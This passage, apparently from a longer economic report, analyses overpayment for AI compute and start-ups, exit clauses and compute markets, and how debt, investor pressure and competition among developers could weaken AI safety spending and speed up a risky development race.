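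Oracle's contract with OpenAI carries both risks. Scott (2026) puts it at $300 billion over five years, or $60 billion a year on average. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, so OpenAI's revenue has to grow a great deal before the company can comfortably pay Oracle and its other suppliers.

*Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle raised $20 billion in November by selling debt and shares, then announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". This answers doubts about whether Oracle can afford to build the data centres, but not whether OpenAI can pay for them, which matters more for a winner's curse. Oracle does not expect to generate more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year, so it will have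 spent most of the money before it learns whether OpenAI can pay.

Microsoft's behaviour gives mixed evidence about whether Oracle was too optimistic. Microsoft knew OpenAI's finances better than any other supplier, and it had the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity when Oracle signed in 2025. Oracle should have asked why Microsoft was willing to pass up such a large contract. But in October 2025 Microsoft itself accepted a $250 billion commitment from OpenAI, so it can't have thought OpenAI was a hopeless credit risk.

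Suppliers can protect themselves by collecting payment early or releasing their own funding in stages. A September 2026 headline in The Information, *Oracle Keeps a Lid on Capex as Customers Pay Up-Front*, describes the first method. According to Rijo, Google uses a version of the second, since it can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

### What rental prices show

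Rental prices offer a rough test of whether buyers overpaid. In 2023, renting Nvidia's H100, then its leading AI chip, could cost as much as $8 an hour. By October 2024, several suppliers were charging about $2, as Eugene Cheah showed in *$2 H100s* (2024). In June 2025, Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44%.

A developer that signed a three-year contract in 2023 for H100s at $4 per chip-hour, and could have rented them for an average of $2.50 over the same period, paid about $39,000 more per chip, roughly what the chip cost. But in 2023 buyers could not easily rent large numbers of H100s at any price. A developer that used the chips to release a model a year earlier may have earned back the difference.

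By 2026 computing capacity was scarce again. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, under terms SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $5.27 per chip-hour. About 220,000 of the chips were in SpaceX's older data centre, Colossus 1, and many of those were H100s or the slightly newer H200s. Even if the other 105,000 chips were worth $8 an hour each, Anthropic was paying almost $4 an hour for each of the older ones. A buyer who had signed a long contract for H100s at $2 an hour in late 2024 had therefore done very well.

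Anthropic's own accounts show the same scarcity. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic's statement that the $5.0 billion of short-term computing it bought in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. A premium of just 13% would have exceeded the quarter's operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic had evidently ordered too little in advance, whereas one would expect a buyer suffering the winner's curse to order too much. The cautious order was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody could have been sure of such rapid growth.

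Prices for future capacity were much lower. 22V Research (2026) put recent contracts with Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt a year for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. SpaceX's May price works out at roughly $30 million, if one estimates the power use of all the chips from the roughly 300 megawatts that Anthropic announced for Colossus 1. So buyers were paying about twice as much per megawatt for older chips immediately as for better chips later. Buyers pay some of the difference for flexibility, and long contracts also help suppliers borrow. But the gap suggests that neither side expects the shortage to last, so a long contract at today's short-term prices would be dangerous.

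Price movements alone can't show whether there was a winner's curse, because they affect all buyers with long contracts. Those buyers seemed to have overpaid when prices fell after 2023, and seemed to have got a good deal when prices rose in 2026. Their errors were mostly shared, like those of the oil companies in 1980–82. A better test would compare developers that signed for the same chips in the same month. If the ones that outbid more rivals paid more and used less of what they bought, that would be evidence of a winner's curse. Outsiders can't yet run this test because large contracts are private.

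### How long the chips stay useful

Companies' accounts also differ on how long AI chips last. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

The value of used equipment depends on how quickly its rental income falls. Suppose a chip and its equipment cost $48,000 and rent for $20,000 in the first year, and the rent falls 30% each year. An owner who spreads the cost evenly over six years will still have the equipment on the books at $24,000 after three. But it will earn only about $15,000 in its last three years, even before paying for electricity, so the book value is at least $9,000 too high. If a shortage pushes up the rent on old chips, as in 2026, the book value may be too low instead.

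A long contract can move this risk from the owner to the user. A developer that commits to renting a particular chip for five years pays even if the chip is obsolete after three. If the contract ends first, the owner has to find a new tenant. According to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026), Microsoft is leaving a 2023 agreement to rent Nvidia equipment from Oracle, and the equipment is now out of date. Oracle has to find another use for it, though at present that may not be difficult.

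Contracts that set a minimum amount of spending are harder to judge. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion over ten years but has not published the prices. Amazon will replace the chips at least once in those ten years. If Amazon's prices fall with the market's, Anthropic will get more computing for its money. If the contract fixes prices near today's level, Anthropic could be paying far too much by 2035.

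### Exit clauses and staged orders

Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, the notice period would cost about $9.3 billion, much less than the headline figure of $120.5 billion.

But SpaceX can end the contract too. Suppose two companies agree on $3 an hour, and next year's market price is equally likely to be $2 or $4. If only the buyer can leave, that right is worth 50 cents an hour to it on average, because it can keep paying $3 if the price rises and leave if the price falls. If the seller can also leave, it will do so when the price rises to $4, so the buyer has no protection against a price rise. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports Musk saying that SpaceX asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back".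 Anthropic should therefore treat the contract as a short rental that both sides may renew, not as three years of secure capacity.

Developers can also order in stages. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic secures buildings and power early but puts off ordering chips until it knows better what it needs. 22V Research estimates that a building with power costs about $2 million per megawatt a year, one-eighth of the full price. Suppose a gigawatt costs $16 billion a year and is equally likely to earn $24 billion or $8 billion. A developer that orders everything at once breaks even on average. One that first pays $2 billion for the building, and orders chips only if demand is strong, makes $8 billion half the time and loses $2 billion the other half, for an average profit of $3 billion. Ordering in stages works only if the developer can still buy chips at a reasonable price when it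 needs them. In a shortage, developers that ordered early will have taken most of the chips.

### Resale, futures and the Auctionomics proposal

Companies already resell computing capacity on a large scale. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays in sending data and mismatched chips, and rented the site to Anthropic, which had a better use for it (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). SpaceX told American regulators that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left. That was probably true in 2026, but it depended on the shortage of computing capacity continuing.

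Compute futures would let companies fix a price in advance without buying the capacity. A developer that had committed to pay $3 an hour for 2028 could sell futures at $3. If the market price fell to $2, it would lose $1 an hour on any capacity it rented out but gain $1 on the futures. A public futures price would also reduce the winner's curse, because each developer could compare its own forecast with everyone else's before signing. But reliable buyers would be hard to find, because the natural buyers are other AI companies, which would be least able to pay if demand for AI collapsed. Futures could therefore cover ordinary price swings, but probably not the trillion-dollar mistake Amodei described.

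In 2025 Auctionomics, a company co-founded by Paul Milgrom, and the exchange builder OneChronos proposed an auction market for computing. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, explains that the market would use combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on packages. Suppose one developer would pay $20 million to use a cluster of chips for 30 consecutive days, but would have no use for the chips for only 15 days. A second developer would pay $12 million for the first 15 days, and a third would pay $11 million for the last 15. If the seller auctioned the two halves separately, the first developer might win only one and pay for time it couldn't use. Package bids remove that risk, and the auction gives the chips to the other two developers, who together value them at $23 million.

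Bidders could also name substitutes, such as more of an older chip at a lower price. OneChronos's chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, argues that buyers would value computing more if they knew they could resell it. He has a commercial interest in the exchange, but the newsvendor example supports his argument. The market would also give developers a regular public price to check their estimates against, whereas most of them now phone a supplier for a quote.

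Salmon reported in September 2025 that the two companies were hinting at an imminent launch. Such a market would suit existing chips better than unbuilt data centres. A supplier generally can't borrow billions for a new site based on next month's auction prices, so it would still want a developer to sign a multi-year contract in advance.

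## What overpayment does to the AI race and to safety spending

On the simplest view, overpayment has no effect on what a company does next. Suppose an AI developer has paid $10 billion for a start-up worth $6 billion, and must now decide whether to release a model at once or test it for another three months. The wasted $4 billion is gone either way, so the developer should choose the option with the better expected results from now on. By the same reasoning, a phone company's licence fee should not affect its prices, and the evidence from spectrum auctions mostly supports that.

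The effect also depends on who overpaid. An investor who overpays for newly issued shares gives the developer extra money that it never has to repay, whereas a developer that overpays for computing, a start-up or a researcher has less money left. The extra money from investors can speed up the race by paying for more computing, but the worry about safety budgets comes mainly from developers' own purchases.

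The sunk-cost argument fails when an overpayment changes the company's later choices. An overpriced contract can commit the company to years of fixed payments, and a purchase on credit leaves it with debt. A high share price raises investors' expectations. Managers may also be reluctant to give up on something that cost so much.

### Why debt can favour a hasty release

Suppose a careful release of a new model is certain to earn a company $7 billion, while a hasty release has an equal chance of earning $12 billion or nothing. The careful release earns $1 billion more on average. But the company's owners receive only what is left after it pays its debts, and if it can't pay them, the lenders bear the rest of the loss.

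| Debt and release | Owners' average | Lenders' average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes $1bn, careful | $6.0bn | $1.0bn | $7bn |
| Owes $1bn, hasty | $5.5bn | $0.5bn | $6bn |
| Owes $8bn, careful | $0 | $7.0bn | $7bn |
| Owes $8bn, hasty | $2.0bn | $4.0bn | $6bn |

Owners of the company that owes $1 billion prefer the careful release. If the company owes $8 billion, a careful release leaves them with nothing, so they prefer the hasty release, which gives them $4 billion half the time. The lenders lose more from this choice than the owners gain. Owners switch to preferring the hasty release when the debt passes $2 billion. A company that owed $1 billion and then borrowed $7 billion to buy something worthless would therefore switch from the careful release to the hasty one, even though the purchase was a sunk cost.

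Debt overhang can lead a company to neglect safety even when it isn't gambling. Suppose the company that owes $8 billion plans the careful release, which would earn it $7 billion. Spending another $1 billion on testing would raise those earnings to $8.5 billion. The owners would have to put up the $1 billion, but they would get back only $500 million after the lenders took their $8 billion. They would refuse, although the testing is worth more than it costs. If the company owed only $1 billion, its owners would keep the whole $1.5 billion increase and would pay for the testing.

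A take-or-pay commitment works like debt only to the extent that the computing is worth less than its price. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion. If the computing were worth only 60% of its price, $360 billion of that commitment would act like debt. Investors valued Anthropic's shares at about $2.2 trillion in early December 2026, so its owners have far too much to lose to want this kind of gamble. But that could change quickly, because a collapse in demand for AI would lower the value of both the shares and the computing.

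Owners without debt can also have a reason to be hasty. If the hasty release had an equal chance of earning $16 billion or nothing, they would choose it because it would earn $8 billion on average. They would still choose it if a failure also did $10 billion of damage to other people, unless they had to pay for the damage. Overpayment can worsen this problem, but the problem would exist without it.

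### Pressure from investors and past decisions

Investors who pay a high price for shares expect high profits, and managers may take risks to deliver them. According to The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, a study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates at American workplaces whose companies just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those whose companies beat the forecasts comfortably or missed them.

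Peter Madsen found a similar pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. Accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target. For every 10% that its results differed from the target in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to hit a target, but thinks people take risks without noticing when they are trying to reach a goal.

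If AI companies behave the same way, the most dangerous quarter for a listed developer may be one in which an early release would be just enough to meet its forecast. A developer that is certain to miss its forecast has less to gain from hurrying. So the danger depends less on the share price than on how close the company is to meeting the expectations behind it.

Past spending can also influence managers directly. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied takeovers in which the buyer agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between signing and completion, the purchase cost more for reasons unrelated to the target's quality. The sample covered 558 acquisitions between 1980 and 2016, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A cost at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th made buyers 8% to 9% less likely to sell the business later.

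This is better evidence of sunk-cost thinking than a list of failed projects that managers kept alive, because the extra cost was close to random. But Guenzel measured sales of businesses, so the link to safety is an inference. A developer that overpaid for a coding start-up might keep the start-up's product on the market after finding a dangerous flaw, or might just keep losing money on it.

### Money and safety in other industries

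Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched American injury records with company accounts for 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces rose the following year by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept people off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so accidents are unlikely to have caused the borrowing.

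Badly run companies might both borrow too much and injure more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States temporarily cut the tax on profits that companies brought home from abroad.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts were about to fall due.
- Large swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

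In each case, workplaces had fewer injuries when their owners had more cash. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that raising yearly cash flow by about 15% of a company's assets would reduce injuries by 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4% respectively. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, and in the credit-freeze test, injury rates in the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the freeze. All three tests are unlikely to point the same way by chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

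Lenders may not prevent the problem. In the example of the two releases, they would prefer the careful one, but they may also want the company to save money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse when creditors pressured companies that had broken the terms of their loans.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin was associated with a 7.4% fall in its accident rate the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The basic estimate was imprecise, but the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record.

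The relationship was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest ones. She suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily, or that safety inspectors may constrain them more tightly. The largest AI developers can also raise money easily, but no AI regulator inspects them as closely as aviation regulators inspect airlines.

Debt can pay for investment that makes an airline safer, but it also gives the owners less reason to avoid risk. In *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) found that the benefit outweighed the harm at financially healthy airlines, while the reverse was true at airlines in difficulty. This matches the example, in which a small debt does no harm.

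Safety can get worse when business is good, as well as when money is short. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how safety at American metal mines changed with world prices for the mines' products in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. Higher prices gave mines more money for safety, but also made it more costly to stop production for repairs or training. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. When a mine received extra cash without a higher price for its output, injuries fell.

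AI developers in late 2026 looked more like mines in a price boom than like struggling airlines. When computing is scarce, a developer that uses chips for safety testing gives up revenue from customers or progress on its next model. If it has ordered too much computing, the spare chips cost almost nothing to use. Overpaying for capacity could therefore make safety research cheaper, though the developer might not use the spare chips for it.

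These studies suggest that financial pressure makes safety somewhat worse, with most of the estimated effects between 5% and 12%. They can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI, because workplace injuries are common enough for companies to count and learn from, while the AI accidents that people fear most are rare or have never happened. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that companies cut safety spending readily because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The benefits of AI safety research are at least as slow to arrive and at least as hard to measure.

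### Why the least worried developer goes first

The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse but concerns danger instead of price. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has only a rough estimate of whether the action would do good. If any of them can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

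Suppose that releasing a model carries a 10% chance of disaster, and that five developers estimate this chance with independent errors of up to 6 percentage points in either direction. The lowest of their estimates averages 6%, by the earlier formula for the highest of five signals, applied in reverse. If each developer would release the model at an estimate of 7% or less, a single developer has a 25% chance of releasing it by mistake, but the chance that at least one of the five would do so is 76%.

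Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example in which an action has a true value of −1 and the typical error in people's estimates is 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. They recommend a correction much like bid shading, in which each person asks what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. Someone acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If good and bad actions are equally likely to begin with, each of two people should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four people only if it is at least 1.

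The mistakes of overbidding and releasing a dangerous AI system both come from ignoring that the most optimistic participant is probably too optimistic, and both get worse as the number of participants grows. But a careful bidder who loses an auction keeps its money, whereas a careful developer that holds back may lose customers and is still exposed to any disaster its rival causes. A developer therefore has less to gain than a bidder from correcting its estimate, and a rational one might go ahead with a release it knew was dangerous.

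A rival's restraint is also ambiguous, because the rival may have seen a danger or its model may simply not have been ready. If all five developers rely on the same safety tests, they will mostly make the same errors, so correcting for being the most optimistic helps little.

Some critics think the unilateralist's curse is overstated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse mainly affects people who fail to correct their estimates, though people wrongly treat it as a flaw in all collective action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to hold back. Many useful things have happened because one person ignored a cautious majority. That is a good reason to reject a general rule against acting alone, but it is a weaker reason when a mistake could be irreversible.

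Overpayment could make this selection worse if developers who are optimistic about profits also tend to be optimistic about safety. The developers with the highest forecasts of demand win the most computing, so the companies least worried about danger would then get the most. This link is plausible, but it is a conjecture, and someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful might forecast both high demand and great danger.

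### Where overpayment enters models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Danger rises with the number of teams and with how much each would mind another winning. It can also rise when teams know more about each other's progress.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. The companies race if this risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can persist. Holding back is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their most capable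 models, because one can build a large lead before the other responds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a laboratory race in which people were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after a rival had done so.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from competition. The paper considers three developers during the "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If the developers race, Gan estimates that the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule holding all three to the pace that maximises their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

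The gap in risk has two causes. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest, and each wants to finish first to win a commercial prize. Removing the contest for the prize alone would close 91% of the gap. If developers already counted all the danger they added, removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The average of these two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

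These figures describe a scenario, not the actual industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would devote half their computing to making AI more capable. The result helps show how the two causes interact, but it is not evidence that competition causes 65% of the real danger.

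None of the three models includes overpayment, but it could be added to each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it would have much the same effect as enmity between developers, because a developer that can't pay for its computing unless it wins has more reason to fear a rival's victory.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fixed payments give the owners less to lose in a disaster. Suppose the two companies' profits grow by 4% a year if both race and 2% if both keep pace with safety research, and that they discount future money at 10% a year. If racing carries a constant 2% yearly risk of disaster, racing and pacing are each worth 12.5 times the companies' current yearly profit. If the companies must also make a fixed yearly payment equal to half of that profit, which stops if disaster strikes, pacing is worth 7.5 times current yearly profit and racing 8.3 times. The companies would then do better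 to race unless the yearly risk exceeded about 2.8%.

Gan's model allows a similar calculation. He works out how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer would accept it:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead helps in the contest, and π is the prize's share of the total stakes. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of one-half, a month of delay has to reduce cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule common to all three developers, 0.25 points would be enough.

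Debt makes the prize a larger share of what is at stake. Suppose the prize is $3 trillion and each of three developers also has $1 trillion that it would keep if it lost the contest but lose in a catastrophe. The prize is then half of the $6 trillion at stake. If each developer owes $500 billion, it has only $500 billion to keep, and the prize is two-thirds of the remaining $4.5 trillion. The required reduction rises to about 10.8 points. Gan finds that a slightly lower figure is enough to push developers to the model's upper limit, where they devote 95% of their computing to capability research. The takeoff then lasts 14.6 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

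Money wasted in the past has the same effect if the developer would otherwise have kept it, because a catastrophe can't destroy money that is already gone. Overestimating the prize also makes developers move faster. If they all believed a $3 trillion prize was worth $6 trillion, the required reduction would again be about 10.8 points. The optimism that leads a developer to overpay can therefore speed up the race even if the payment itself has no effect.

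### How overpayment could slow the race

Overpayment could also drive a developer out of business. With two developers instead of three, the takeoff in Gan's model lasts 27.7 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. But he assumes the remaining developers have no more computing capacity than before. In practice they might buy the failed company's chips cheaply and hire its researchers, which would undo some of the delay.

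Bidding wars also make computing more expensive, so developers can afford less of it. In Gan's model, halving the computing used for capability research lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. But if high prices halved each developer's total computing, developers in the model would move chips from serving customers to research, because serving customers earns them nothing. They could restore 95% of their original research capacity. Real developers with large bills need revenue from customers, so high prices should slow research more than they do in the model. They may also slow safety research, which uses the same chips.

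A general bust would probably slow the whole industry, but a slower industry is not always safer. Suppose AI capability advances ten steps a year and safety research six. If a bust cuts these to five and three, the gap grows half as fast, and safety research is as far along when any given capability arrives as it would have been without the bust. If it cuts them to five and two, the gap still grows more slowly each year, but safety research is further behind when each capability arrives. Whether a bust helps therefore depends largely on whether companies cut safety research by a larger proportion than their other work.

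Sellers might spend the money that buyers overpay on safety. A founder who sold a start-up for $2 billion more than it was worth could fund a large research institute, while a chipmaker with the same windfall would be more likely to build more chips. Even if the money were well spent, developers may respond to better safety research by going faster, which would offset some of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but only to 66% once racing developers speed up.

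### What AI companies have done

There is little public evidence on AI companies' own safety budgets, and much of it concerns competition more than debt. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check new models, down from several months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That month it also revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had raised money at a $300 billion valuation weeks earlier, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to explain these changes.

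Anthropic's public support for slowing down does not seem to have varied with its finances. According to R&D World, the company raised the idea of pausing AI development around the time it was expecting its first profitable quarter, with an operating profit of about $559 million. In September 2026, in a quarter when the company made an operating loss, its chief executive called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support.

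A company gives up little by supporting a slowdown until it has to act on it. Anthropic's computing commitments continued to grow that autumn. This does not prove that it was insincere, because a developer that slowed its research could use the chips to serve customers. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, so it might have gained if its rivals slowed down. Some critics of government action to slow AI warn that it could mainly protect the established companies.

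The commitments that companies have signed do not limit how fast they develop AI. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. He expects it could reduce the danger by improving safety work, but would leave each company with as much to gain from going faster as before.

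Anthropic's swing from profit to loss in the third quarter of 2026, followed by its public offering in November, could provide a more direct test. If the share of its computing devoted to safety fell in the third quarter and recovered after the offering, that would resemble Cohn and Wardlaw's findings. If the share fell only when customers' demand for computing was highest, that would be closer to the case of the mines, where the pressure came from having too many profitable uses for the same equipment.
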